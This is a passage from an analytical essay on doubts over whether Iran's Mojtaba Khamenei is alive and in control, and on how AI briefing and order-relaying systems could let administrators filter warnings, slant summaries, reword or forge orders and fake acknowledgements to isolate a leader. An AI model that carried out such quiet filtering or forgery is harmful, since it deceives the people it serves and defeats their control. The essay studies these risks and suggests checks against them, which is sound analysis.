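In mid-March, someone else read Khamenei's first message on state television. The Greek site Newsbomb noted several typing errors in the published text and cited an unnamed source in Tehran who said the Guards had dictated it. A week later, the Azerbaijani site Haqqin.az compared the signatures on his first two messages and found them identical to the smallest detail. Nobody signs exactly the same way twice, so at least one was a copy. But busy offices often reproduce a leader's signature, so a copy does not show that he was dead or had not approved the text.

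In early April a video appeared of Khamenei entering a military command room and studying a map of Israeli nuclear sites. It was AI-generated and did not include his voice, according to 24ur's *Neuradno*. The video may have been meant more as propaganda than deception, but it gave viewers a reason to distrust later footage. 24ur also relayed a report in *The Times* of London on a memo to Gulf governments, supposedly based on American and Israeli intelligence, which described him as unconscious in the city of Qom. Both countries were at war with Iran and stood to gain if Iranians believed he was incapacitated. In the April account of the couriers, an Iranian official with the opposite interest described him as gravely injured but mentally sharp.

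Mojtaba Khamenei missed his father's funeral in July, and Reuters noted that he did not even send a written message to the main ceremonies. Al Bawaba's *Mojtaba Khamenei's "funeral appearance" sparks online frenzy* (2026) describes how videos that supposedly showed him there spread on social media. In September a religious singer close to the family claimed that the shrine's custodian had told him Khamenei arrived at the shrine around midnight and stayed by the coffin until seven. In *Where is Mojtaba?*, Azarmehr (2026) objects that all the supposed witnesses are unnamed and that none has confirmed the story.

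The Iranian news agency Mehr published a video of Mojtaba Khamenei on 8 August without saying when or where it was filmed, according to Xinhua's *Iranian news agency releases rare video of Supreme Leader Mojtaba* (2026). The video lasted less than 15 seconds, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran releases undated video of Supreme Leader Mojtaba Khamenei*. He appeared to be speaking to the men around him, but the Russian radio station Govorit Moskva reported that music replaced the sound. More footage that Iranian media released on 24 August dates from before he took office, according to a caption in *Iran's disfigured supreme leader remains invisible six months into an existential war*, by Hafezi and McDowall (2026).

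On 22 September several Iranian agencies published an image of a handwritten letter to General Majid Mousavi, who commands the Guards' aerospace force. The writer praises a report by Mousavi, asks him to keep working on the "supply chain" and urges him to take care of his life. The Persian-language site Gooya News points out that the agencies published handwriting rather than a picture or a voice recording. An expert could compare the letter with older samples of Khamenei's handwriting, but a forger could use the same samples to imitate his hand.

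The most disputed footage came out on 22 November. It supposedly shows the March meeting at which the Assembly of Experts chose Mojtaba Khamenei, and it belongs to a forthcoming documentary, according to the news aggregator HeadTopics. Azarmehr (2026) lists several problems with it in *Iran's new proof that Mojtaba is alive falls flat again*, written for the Middle East Forum, an American think tank hostile to the Iranian government. Three of the clerics on the platform hardly move, so he asks whether AI generated them. About 30 clerics are visible, although the official attendance was 59. The room looks like a convention centre in Qom, but one member of the Assembly had said the meeting was at the Jamkaran mosque.

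Some of this may have an innocent explanation. HeadTopics quotes an Assembly member who said voting began in absentia, with officials taking sealed envelopes to members one at a time, so more members could have voted than were in the room. Elderly men may also sit still through a short clip. But the dispute hardly affects the question of who governs now, because even a genuine recording would show only how Khamenei got the job in March.

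### What the president saw

President Pezeshkian should be the best witness, since he has said more than once that he met Khamenei. In May he said they had met in person for two and a half hours and described the atmosphere as cordial, according to Euronews' *Iran's president says he met Ayatollah Mojtaba Khamenei amid persistent health rumours*.

In August the broadcaster Iran International gave a very different version, according to Mint's *Iran President Masoud Pezeshkian reportedly questioned if he met Mojtaba Khamenei*. In this account, Pezeshkian got his meeting only after threatening to resign, heard a voice in a dark car without seeing the speaker, and later asked his aides whether it had been Khamenei. Newsbomb's fuller account of the report adds that it was unclear whether he asked out of real doubt or anger at his treatment. Politis' *Mystery Meeting Between Pezeshkian and Khamenei*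 notes that Iran International is an opposition outlet, and it benefits from a story that humiliates the president and raises doubt about whether the leader is really there.

*The Times* and *The New York Times* then published their own versions. Digi24's *Ayatollahul desfigurat și lupta internă pentru putere de la Teheran* brought the one from *The Times* to Romanian readers.

| Account | Setting | How they communicated | Length |
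|---|---|---|---|
| Pezeshkian in public, May | Not given | In person | Two and a half hours |
| Iran International, August | Commercial car with tinted windows, in Tehran | By voice in the dark, without a handshake | A few minutes |
| *The Times*, relayed by Digi24 | Back seat of a car, on a July night | Beside a man whose face he could not see | Short |
| *The New York Times*, relayed by The Jerusalem Post | Ambulance with blacked-out windows | Video link to a supposed go-between | Not given |

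The three press accounts agree that Pezeshkian was in a vehicle with darkened windows and came away unsure whom he had dealt with. They disagree about almost everything else, including whether Khamenei was there. They may describe separate encounters, or one story that changed as people in Tehran passed it on. Because all the sources are anonymous, the three accounts could agree because they all trace back to one aide.

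The claim that Pezeshkian had to threaten to resign to see Khamenei also conflicts with the April report on the couriers, in which Pezeshkian, a heart surgeon, was helping to care for him. At least one of these accounts is probably wrong, although the Guards could have restricted Pezeshkian's access later.

Pezeshkian's own statements about his contact with Khamenei have varied. On 21 July he said their interactions were increasing daily. On 5 August he told state television that communication was "very difficult at the moment", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Pezeshkian says communication with Iran’s supreme leader ‘very difficult’*. Five days later he said they had met for seven hours. In a CBS News interview aired on 27 September, he called Khamenei completely healthy and said they had met twice, ABP Live reports. A president gains authority over rival officials by claiming long talks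 with the leader, and he could lose his post by admitting that he could not get any.

### Who governs Iran

Iranian officials maintain that Khamenei makes the decisions. In a late-August Reuters report, carried in Daily Sabah's *Iran’s unseen supreme leader fuels questions over who is in charge*, they said he had delegated daily business to a small group but held frequent meetings and had the final say on all major questions. Only a few officials had direct contact with him, and they released nothing about him for fear of helping the United States find him. 1news.az's *Iranian authorities explain Mojtaba Khamenei's lack of public appearances* reports that the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, gave the same explanation in November.

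The danger to Khamenei was real, since an airstrike had just killed his father, and he would have had good reason to hide even if he was free and healthy. His silence was therefore weaker evidence that he was captive or incapacitated than it would be for most leaders. But the same officials would also have cited the danger if he had been unconscious, because the state's continuity and their own positions depended on having a leader.

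Azarmehr claims the opposite, that a six-man council rules in Khamenei's name. He does not show how he knows this, and he writes for an organisation that would welcome the government's fall. Unnamed officials told *The New York Times* that many people, including Pezeshkian, doubted the messages, but these officials have interests too. Several of their stories favour Pezeshkian's side, which wanted a settlement with Washington and has reason to question orders that encourage its opponents. In July, according to APA's *Pezeshkian persuaded Iran's Supreme Leader to agree to talks with the US* (2026), officials told the same newspaper that Pezeshkian had persuaded Khamenei to accept negotiations, which would mean that Khamenei has a say.

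Foreign leaders have also contradicted each other. Donald Trump said in July that there was a 90% chance Khamenei was dead, while Israel's prime minister said soon afterwards that Khamenei was alive, according to the Greek site Newsit. Neither leader published any evidence, but the Israeli statement deserves slightly more weight because Israel gains little by conceding that he had survived.

Outlook India's *Who Runs Iran As Mojtaba Khamenei Continues To Rule From The Shadows?* explains that under Iran's constitution, decisions of the Supreme National Security Council, which the president chairs, take effect only after the supreme leader confirms them. Whoever can produce a confirmation that others accept can therefore make a policy lawful. The constitution also provides for a temporary leadership council if the leader cannot do his job, but by late November the authorities had not announced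 that they were using this provision.

Rival factions can use an unseen leader's ambiguous message almost as well as a forged one. A message in Khamenei's name accepted the June agreement with Washington because the council and Pezeshkian had endorsed it, but said that he held a different view "on principle". Hard-liners quoted this against the agreement. That same month a lawmaker, Mahmoud Nabavian, went further and described secret letters from Khamenei about the negotiations, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian MP leaks Khamenei letters on US deal, sparks legal action*. *Mahmoud Nabavian's secret letters claim triggers IRIB broadcast cutoff* (Webb, 2026) reports that state television cut off the broadcast and removed it from the archive, though the site that published it is weak evidence by itself. "Rival factions can all claim to know what the leader really wants," Alex Vatanka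 of the Middle East Institute told Reuters. If the leader appeared in public, anyone who made a false claim would risk being corrected the same day.

Official reports of contact became more frequent in the autumn. The parliament's speaker, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, and the head of the judiciary both reportedly met Khamenei in the same week of October, but nobody disclosed the place or time of the judiciary chief's meeting, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran’s judiciary chief said to meet Khamenei*. Khamenei's website said he met military commanders on 31 October. On 9 November Pezeshkian said Khamenei had told officials to end the state of "neither war nor peace" with the United States through negotiation. A written message to the Basij followed on 26 November.

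The evidence is most consistent with a wounded leader who is alive, takes part in some large decisions and sees few people. Faking this would require officials from competing factions to keep a shared secret for nine months while accusing one another of treason. That is possible, because they would all lose if the office collapsed, but it would be easier for six men who agreed with each other. How freely he acts is much less clear. He may have chosen his isolation for safety, or the people protecting him may be imposing some of it, and outsiders would see the same use of couriers either way. Even a Basij member in Qom who believed that Khamenei was making the key decisions told Reuters that he needed to hear the leader's voice.

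### Code words, call-backs and signatures

A recording of Khamenei's voice would probably prove less than that militiaman hopes. According to Newsbomb, Khamenei has never given a public speech, and the only video message attributed to him dates from the year before his appointment. Most Iranians don't know his voice well enough to recognise it the way Remer recognised Hitler's. His colleagues could recognise it, but they also have the strongest reasons to say that a recording is genuine.

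A code word is the simplest alternative. The leader and a commander agree on it in advance, and the commander asks for it when an unusual order arrives. A cloned voice is useless to a caller who does not know the word. Anyone listening learns the word the first time it is used, so the leader and commander need a numbered list and must cross out each word after use. The list works on paper and would suit a courier network. They can also agree on a duress word, which sounds like a correct answer but warns the commander that somebody is forcing the leader to speak. It works only until the captors find out about it.

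In a call-back, the recipient hangs up and rings the leader on a number he already has, as King Juan Carlos told a doubtful general to do in 1981. This defeats an impostor on an unknown phone, such as the one who posed as Rubio, but the network administrator can still route the returned call to the same cloned voice.

Digital signatures remove the need to trust the line. The signer has two linked numbers, a private key he keeps secret and a public key he gives to everyone. Software reduces the message to a short number called a hash, which almost certainly changes if anyone alters a word. It then combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature.

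In a toy version of the widely used RSA method, the public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. Suppose that the hash of an order is 4. The signer raises 4 to the power 7, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder:

4⁷ mod 33 = 16

The commander receives the order with the signature 16, and checks it with the public key:

16³ mod 33 = 4

This matches the hash he computes from the order himself, so he accepts it. If a courier had changed the text so that its hash became 5, the check would still give 4 and the commander would see the mismatch. Anyone can work out the private key when the public number is as small as 33, but real keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, and no known computer can break them in a useful time.

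Khamenei could use this without a telephone. A computer with no network connection could sign an order and print the signature as a QR code for a courier to carry. Each order would also need a date or serial number, so that a plotter could not deliver an old signed order again months later.

The public key must reach people before the crisis. If a government publishes one after its leader has disappeared, citizens can check only that the same key signed every message, and a council writing in his name could have created that key. A king or president who takes office in public can give his key to foreign ambassadors and his own commanders on the first day, but as far as outsiders know, Khamenei had no such opportunity.

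Content provenance applies the same idea to pictures. Under the main industry standard, C2PA, a camera or editing program attaches a signed record of when and how it made a file, and later programs add their changes. Such a record could have shown when the silent clip that Mehr released was filmed. But websites often remove these records, so a missing one proves little. A camera can also attach a valid record to footage of a screen playing a forged video.

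Releasing a recording to prove that a leader is speaking can also put him at risk. Newsbomb reports that the website of the Tehran newspaper Hamshahri published a video claiming that foreign agencies could find Khamenei from background noise and the hum of the electricity supply in any recording. The claim is partly sound. Mains frequency drifts slightly from second to second, and analysts can work out when a recording was made by matching the drift in its hum against a log of the grid's frequency. Because the drift is nearly the same across a connected grid, this method is much better at identifying the time than the place. The hum could therefore help to show that a recording was new. His staff could reduce the remaining risk by releasing the recording after he had moved.

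A valid signature proves that someone used the leader's key on that message, but not that the leader was free or even present. Captors may take the device that holds the key, or force him to sign. Suppose they send a message with a valid signature in one out of every five cases where he has lost control. The doubtful commander then receives 40 such messages from captors for every 50 from free leaders, so he can be only 56% sure that a message came from a free leader. That is just enough for him to obey, but far below the 96% he reached when almost nobody could forge a message.

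A leader could require a second official to sign his most important orders, so that captors would need two keys. But that official could also block the leader by refusing to sign. A long conversation in person with someone who knows the leader well and does not depend on his guards would be harder to fake, and would give the visitor a chance to judge whether the leader was speaking freely. According to the press accounts, Pezeshkian was asking for something like this when he threatened to resign, and Khamenei's guards would not let him shake hands.

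## AI that prepares the leader's briefings

Mojtaba Khamenei's couriers can hold back a letter, but they cannot condense a hundred pages of intelligence into one page, as an AI system can in seconds. Several governments now use such systems on papers that officials, ministers or leaders read. If a summary leaves out a plot, a leader can miss it even when his telephones work and his guards are loyal.

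Leaders relied on other people's judgement long before AI. *AI and expertise*, by a counterintelligence analyst using the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as decision-makers delegating both observation and interpretation to a service. When the service passes part of that work to an AI system, the leader also depends on whoever built the system and whoever decides what it may read.

### Confirmed uses and plans

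The US president's main intelligence briefing is the President's Daily Brief, which a former official interviewed by The Cipher Brief compared to a classified newspaper. CIA analysts write most of it, and briefers take it to a few dozen senior officials. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) makes the stronger claim that no human helped write it. Neither account indicates that the report reached the president.

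The CIA's larger changes are still plans. Ellis said that AI "coworkers" would help analysts draft key judgments, the short conclusions that a busy reader may read first and sometimes alone. Semafor reports that he expects these coworkers to be in all the agency's analytic platforms within two years. CIA director John Ratcliffe has said the agency cannot wait for a risk-free approach (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*). In March 2026 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence was still writing a policy framework and standards for AI across the intelligence agencies (Defense One, 2026, *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption*).

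The United Arab Emirates has brought AI closest to the top of a government. In June 2025 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, said that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the Cabinet from January 2026 (The National, *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member*, 2025). Later in 2026 the Cabinet launched a "Cabinet AI Advisor" made up of 32 specialised AI advisors, which assess the effects of proposals and recommend what to do, using "an approved set of inputs and sources" (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*). This official press release confirms the launch but gives no evidence of how much ministers rely on the advice.

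Dmitry Peskov, Putin's spokesman, said in November 2025 that AI helped prepare the president's televised phone-in and process citizens' appeals. In 2026 he said that Kremlin staff do not use neural networks to prepare reports for the president, but do use them quite actively to process "reference information", according to Kommersant's *Песков рассказал о применении ИИ в администрации президента*. This distinction may mean little in practice, because an official who writes a report himself but takes the background from an AI system still depends on what the system selected.

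Japan's Digital Agency is testing an AI application that helps officials prepare ministers' answers to lawmakers. It drafts several answers to a question within minutes and predicts the follow-up questions, according to UA.News' *Japan tests AI app for officials’ parliamentary responses*, which relays The Japan Times. One of its modes takes political considerations into account. Officials edit the drafts and give final approval. The application runs on Gennai, a platform for about 180,000 government employees that already summarises documents and searches past parliamentary answers. Nippon.com's *ＡＩ源内、複数作業を自動化* reports that officials will also be able to share "skills" there, such as a veteran's knowledge that a certain lawmaker likes to ask about data.

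South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, consults chatbots himself. He posted an answer from Google's Gemini to support his view that the heads of two investigative agencies could attend Cabinet meetings. His office said he had used it to verify legal facts, not to make government decisions, according to The Korea Times' *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* (2026). Before taking office, he said he relied on ChatGPT more than on his aides for research and data analysis, according to The Business Times' *AI won't replace the president. It might govern our decisions*. Donald Trump also says he uses AI, but has refused to say how.

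| Country | In use by late 2026 | Planned, denied or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| United States | At least one AI-generated CIA report; Trump's own use, details undisclosed | AI help with key judgments; no confirmed use in the President's Daily Brief |
| United Arab Emirates | Cabinet AI Advisor | Influence on ministers unknown |
| Russia | Reference information and citizens' appeals | Kremlin denies using AI to prepare the president's reports |
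| Japan | Summaries and searches for officials; draft parliamentary answers on trial | Full launch of the answer-drafting application; shared skills |
| South Korea | Lee's own use of Gemini | Use in his official briefings unknown |

Governments may exaggerate their use of AI to look modern, or play it down to avoid embarrassing a leader. The table therefore shows what they have admitted, which may differ from what their intelligence services do. *Computer says, “war”?* (2026) argues that AI is already beginning to influence states' decisions about going to war.

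### How a warning reaches the leader, or doesn't

Suppose a police report mentions that a general has visited the interior minister's house on three nights. In a typical AI briefing system, the report has to get through several steps before the leader learns of the visits.

An official first decides which sources the system may read. If police files are not on the list, no later step can recover a report they contain. In the Emirati system, whoever approves the "inputs and sources" has this power. An agency's chief may also decide which old reports remain valid. In February 2026 the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, ordered 19 of the agency's products from the past decade retracted or substantially revised on the grounds that they were not independent of politics, according to a CIA press release (2026). If an AI system searched such an archive, a retraction could affect every later answer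 on the subject.

The system then retrieves material relevant to the day's topics. The administrator sets its access permissions and how far back it searches. The police report might be in the archive but closed to the system, perhaps for a good reason such as protecting an informant.

The AI then ranks the documents, because the search may find thousands and the leader will read only a few pages. The office that defines what counts as important has the most control over the ranking. If it favours foreign threats, reports of three domestic visits may end up on page 40.

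A language model then summarises whatever ranked highest. The company that trained the model, the officials who write its standing instructions and any human editor all influence the wording. "Three visits at night" might become "regular contacts between ministries", which is accurate but unlikely to worry anyone.

The leader can ask follow-up questions, but the system normally answers from the same approved sources. The administrator decides whether the leader can open the original documents and who can read the record of his questions. Plotters who could read that record would learn whom he suspects, for example from his questions about a general's movements.

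Some leaders rarely meet even with human briefers. Trump attended only 12 presentations of the President's Daily Brief between his inauguration in January 2025 and early May, according to a Politico report cited by The Cipher Brief. A leader who prefers typing questions to sitting through meetings might ask an AI system more questions than he would ask a briefer, but he would lose the chance to notice a briefer hesitate.

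Small changes at each step can add up. With made-up numbers, suppose that a warning has a 0.9 chance of being in an approved source, a 0.9 chance of retrieval, a 0.8 chance of ranking high enough and a 0.8 chance of surviving the summary:

P(leader reads it) = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.52

If the administrator lowers each of the four chances by 0.1, the chance that the leader reads a given warning falls to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.31. The leader then reads about 310 warnings in a thousand instead of 520, although each change is small and an official could defend it as a way to reduce clutter.

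The company that supplies the model is another gatekeeper, outside the palace. Defense One reports that Anthropic refused to lift restrictions on using its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and that Trump then ordered federal agencies to phase out the company's models. Ellis did not name the company, but said that the CIA could not let "the whims of a single company" limit its use of AI and would buy from several. Buying from several companies makes the agency less dependent on any one of them, but it also gives more power to the official who chooses which model prepares each briefing.

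### A gatekeeper who reports every real plot

A gatekeeper can mislead a leader without hiding any plots, even if the leader knows how he does it. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with a prosecutor who wants to win every case and a judge who wants to convict only the guilty. The prosecutor chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to call, but must report the results honestly. By designing the investigation well, he gets the judge to convict 60% of defendants, although she knows that only 30% are guilty.

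The same numbers work for a leader who is deciding whether to arrest a rival. He makes the arrest if he is at least 50% sure of a plot, and he starts at 30%. Out of 1,000 such rivals, 300 are plotting, and if his briefings are honest he arrests those 300. Now suppose that the gatekeeper wants the rival gone in every case. He sets up the briefing so that it reports a plot for all 300 plotters and for three sevenths of the 700 innocent rivals, which is another 300:

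P(plot | report) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

The leader is now just confident enough to act, so he arrests 600 rivals, half of them innocent. If the gatekeeper accused one more innocent rival, the leader's confidence would fall below 50% and he would ignore all the reports.

These briefings do not help the leader judge more of his rivals correctly. He is right about 700 of them: the 300 plotters he arrests and the 400 innocent rivals he leaves alone. Without the briefings he would arrest nobody and still be right about 700, because that many of his rivals are innocent.

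A gatekeeper who belongs to a plot wants the leader to do nothing. If the leader starts out thinking each rival is 30% likely to be plotting, an uninformative briefing is enough, because he arrests nobody by default. A leader who starts at 70% has to be persuaded. Out of 1,000 rivals, the briefing can clear all 300 who are innocent and just under 300 of the 700 plotters. The leader would then think a cleared rival was slightly less than 50% likely to be plotting, and would spare almost 600 people he would otherwise have arrested.

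An independent source, such as a foreign newspaper or an old friend in the army, limits the damage. Suppose that it reveals the truth in half of all cases, whether or not the rival is guilty. In the other half the leader has only his briefing:

P(arrest) = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.45

Wrongful arrests fall from 300 per thousand to 150. The leader could reduce them further by acting only when he was at least 75% sure, because the gatekeeper could then accuse no more than one seventh of the innocent rivals, or 100 people. But he would also ignore honest evidence that left him 60% sure of a real plot, which would be dangerous.

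Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender cannot distort or hide a result once he has it. Few human aides could meet this condition, since every innocent rival would tempt them to invent another plot. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* relaxes the assumption. In its model, an institution issues its official report only some of the time and otherwise releases whatever message the person influencing it wants. In this leader's case, if the gatekeeper can override the official report more than three sevenths of the time, even an otherwise honest briefing produces too many false alarms, and the leader stops acting on any of them.

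An AI system could strengthen the gatekeeper's position because its instructions apply to every case until someone changes them. That consistency makes its slanted briefings more credible than those of an aide who slants whatever he likes. The formal model favors the leader by assuming he knows exactly how the gatekeeper selects cases. A leader who wrongly believed his briefings were honest would act on every report, at least until the number of reported plots became implausible.

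### Experiments on persuasion and political questions

The model assumes a perfectly rational leader, whereas experiments show how AI affects real people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated a British policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and were paid to prepare. They moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points compared with a non-political chat. AI moved it 4.6 points more.

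The researchers then let 43 of the debaters study the AI that had beaten them, which narrowed the gap to 4.1 points. The gap disappeared only when they restricted the AI to messages of about 50 words at the speed of a human typist. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted AI about 12. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones, since the share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the other side had lied.

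In the last experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence. AI can therefore influence what people do as well as what they say, though making a small donation is very different from arresting a minister.

These results carry over best to the follow-up step, where a leader types questions and gets long, fast answers. They carry over less well in other respects, because the participants were members of the public talking to strangers, and the AI was instructed to persuade them, which an honest briefing system would not be. AI's advantage was also smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points against 7.0. But a president who knows a great deal about foreign policy may still know little about what his own generals are discussing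 that night, so his expertise may not reduce the AI's advantage.

The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from human persuaders. This is less reassuring for a leader than for a voter, because a leader gets a new briefing every day, and if he dismisses a general on bad advice, the general may not get his brigade back when the leader changes his mind.

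A biased drafting tool might also influence the analysts who write the leader's briefings. Hackenburg and colleagues tested conversations rather than drafting tools, so their results are only indirect evidence about this.

A summary can mislead even when nobody has slanted it. If it leaves out "according to one source of unknown reliability", a rumour about a general can look like a finding. An analyst who had read the original report could notice the missing words, but a leader who reads only the summary could not.

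The model's country of origin can also matter. *Inside the Black Box* (2026), a secondary account of a study in *PNAS Nexus*, reports that researchers put 145 politically sensitive questions to four Chinese and five American models. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, was inaccurate 22% of the time, against at most 10% for the American models. But Fortune (2026) reports that some American models applied authoritarian countries' speech restrictions to users who lived elsewhere, in tests of ten commercial models for the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. These tests used direct questions, so they are only indirect evidence about summaries of secret reports, but they should still worry a small state that buys its briefing system from a larger one.

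### When the data flatters the leader

A leader can also be misled when nobody around him intends it. *Spirals of Delusion*, by Farrell, Newman and Wallace, argues that AI can weaken autocracies with plenty of data by "reinforcing their own ideologies and fantasies" (quoted in MediaPost) at the expense of understanding the world. It rejects the common view that AI simply favours such regimes.

Yang, in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, explains one way this could happen. People who fear punishment hide what they think, so their data is less useful for training AI. *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), an earlier summary of his research, describes an experiment with Chinese censorship data. AI censored less accurately where there had been more repression, and its accuracy fell further during crises, when people revealed their real preferences. More data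 did not easily solve the problem.

Yang found that data from freer countries could help. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) is more doubtful, because the coded language people use on Chinese platforms may not resemble posts on X or Facebook. Both points concern censorship, but a briefing system that estimates public support from what people dare to write would face the same shortage of honest data.

The shortage is probably worse for palace coups. The people who matter are a few dozen ministers, generals and bodyguards, who have more to lose than an ordinary critic and put less in writing. Any one country has also had very few coups for a system to learn from. Jason Anastasopoulos and Jie Lian similarly argue that AI does not remove uncertainty for authoritarian rulers, according to the University of Georgia's *The “Calibration Dilemma”*. A ruler who believes that AI removes uncertainty may be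 easier to surprise than one who never had such a system.

Flattering data also helps a disloyal gatekeeper hide his intent. If frightened officials are already sending loyalty reports, he does not have to invent them and can leave the system as it is. Investigators would later find it hard to show that he meant to deceive anyone. In Seoul, two courts disagreed about Park Jong-jun's guilt even though they knew exactly which data his agency had deleted.

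### What a leader can check for himself

AI makes it easier to filter a leader's briefings, mainly because the person doing it needs fewer accomplices. If twenty analysts and editors handle a president's papers, a chief of staff who wants to keep a subject out must give all twenty an instruction that any of them might find odd. With an AI system, he may need only the administrator's help. The leader is also unlikely to notice, because a two-page briefing looks the same whether or not someone has removed a third page, whereas a dead telephone alarmed Gorbachev at once.

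The same technology gives the leader new ways to check on his staff. He could never have read ten thousand cables, but he can now ask a system to search them for a general's name and show him the originals. He can also go outside the official briefing. Policymakers already read intelligence alongside news reports and social media, according to another article in The Cipher Brief. A public chatbot on a private device, like the private mobile phones that some deposed leaders used, is not run by the network administrator. But it has no access to secret reports, and its supplier may keep a record of the leader's questions.

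A leader may also slant the answers himself. The opposition politician Na Kyung-won accused Lee of wording his question to Gemini to get the reply he wanted. According to her, Gemini's output also included a warning that one of the legal justifications for the agency chiefs' attendance could threaten their political neutrality. A human aide who disagreed with the president could have raised that objection without being asked, though he might have been afraid to.

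Asking several models the same question helps, but only with some of the steps. Suppose that the approved sources leave out a vital report with probability 0.2, and that a model which receives it omits it from the summary with probability 0.3. The leader's chance of missing it is:

One model: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44

Two independent models: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.272

A hundred models could not bring the figure below 0.2, because none of them would have had access to the missing source. Real models also make similar mistakes to one another, so adding a second one would help less than this figure suggests. Chatbots can also give different answers to identical questions, as two Carnegie researchers point out in The Korea Times. A leader who compares them will therefore find many disagreements unrelated to a plot.

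Audit logs can record which sources the system searched, what it left out and who changed its instructions. They are useful only if someone other than the administrator keeps them, as the dispute over South Korea's secure phones showed. The leader could also have a few trusted people read a random sample of the raw reports each day and compare them with his briefing. If the system wrongly suppresses 2% of all reports, a daily sample of 50 has a 64% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). Over three daily samples, the chance rises to 95%.

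Checking a random sample of reports would soon expose a gatekeeper who filters heavily, but a palace plot may require him to suppress only one report. If 10,000 arrive that day, a random sample of 50 has a 0.5% chance of including it. The leader is more likely to hear about the general's night visits if the police chief can bring him the report in person, without asking the people who run the briefing system for an appointment.

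## AI that carries the leader's orders

Even a leader with honest briefings needs a way to get his orders out of the palace. In the twentieth century, orders went through telephone operators, cipher clerks and staff officers, any of whom could refuse to pass them on, delay them or warn a friend. If AI systems take over this work, a leader has fewer people's loyalty to worry about, but plotters who want to stop or forge his orders also have fewer people to win over.

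### Drafting, relaying and carrying out

If a president says he wants the capital reinforced, someone has to turn this into an order that names a brigade, a route and a time. A language model can draft the order in seconds, but the president may not know his brigades well enough to notice if it names one whose commander has joined a plot. A staff officer could deceive him in the same way, but might have to explain the choice to colleagues.

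The order then has to reach the right people. Beda's operators in 1991 could refuse to connect a call but could not change what the caller said. An AI system that relays written orders could hold one back, reword it or send it to the wrong commander. Gorbachev knew something was wrong when his telephones went dead, but a system controlled by the plotters could forge plausible acknowledgements from commanders who had received nothing, and the leader might not learn that he was isolated until the troops he had ordered failed to arrive.

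An AI agent is a model that can use tools, such as email or a logistics database, to carry out a task without a person directing each step. An agent told to move a brigade might release the fuel, book the trains and update the list of vehicles allowed through the gates. A forged order could take effect before any clerk could notice anything odd.

The same tools could help a leader who still controls them. In Singh's account, a private call leaves each commander wondering what the others have heard. An AI system could send every commander the same order at once, with a running list of who had acknowledged it, which would have some of the effect of a broadcast. The commanders would have to trust the list, though, and a disloyal administrator could fill it with false acknowledgements.

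### The administrator's five powers

| Power | Use against a leader | What plotters would need with human staff |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Lock him out, or let someone else give orders as him | Operators who refuse his calls and accept an impostor |
| Standing instructions | Hold or reword certain kinds of order | The same odd instruction to everyone who handles his orders |
| Choice of model | Switch to a model that complies more readily | New staff |
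| Logs | Read his orders, or erase evidence of what happened to them | Listeners, and clerks willing to destroy records |
| Shutdown | Stop all his orders at once | Engineers at every exchange |

Standing instructions are text that the administrator writes and the model reads before every request. A single sentence, such as "hold any order that moves troops in the capital until the chief of staff confirms it", would apply to every order the leader gave and would look like a sensible precaution. Administrators of ordinary secure networks already control the logs, as the deleted phone records in Seoul showed, but an AI system's logs would contain the orders as well as the times of calls.

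The KGB's isolation of Gorbachev involved at least three senior officials, Kryuchkov, Plekhanov and Beda, as well as guards and the operators of several exchanges. With an AI system, it might take one official to approve a change and one technician to enter it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each person whose help the plotters need will refuse or raise the alarm with probability 0.1:

Ten people: 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35

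Two people: 0.9² = 0.81

Out of a thousand such plots, about 350 would get past ten people and 810 would get past two.

This overstates the protection that human staff give a leader in a disciplined service. In the surviving log from 1991, the operators carried out Beda's orders without recorded protest, and they probably took their cue from one another. If staff all obey or all refuse together, and refuse one time in ten, the plotters succeed 90% of the time whether they need two people or ten. Automation therefore removes the most protection where staff are used to thinking for themselves.

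### What the American military has deployed

The most detailed official account of AI in a government's chain of command comes from Anthropic's lawsuit against the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, lists facts that neither side disputed. American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In March 2025 the department began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and a month later the company agreed to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government.

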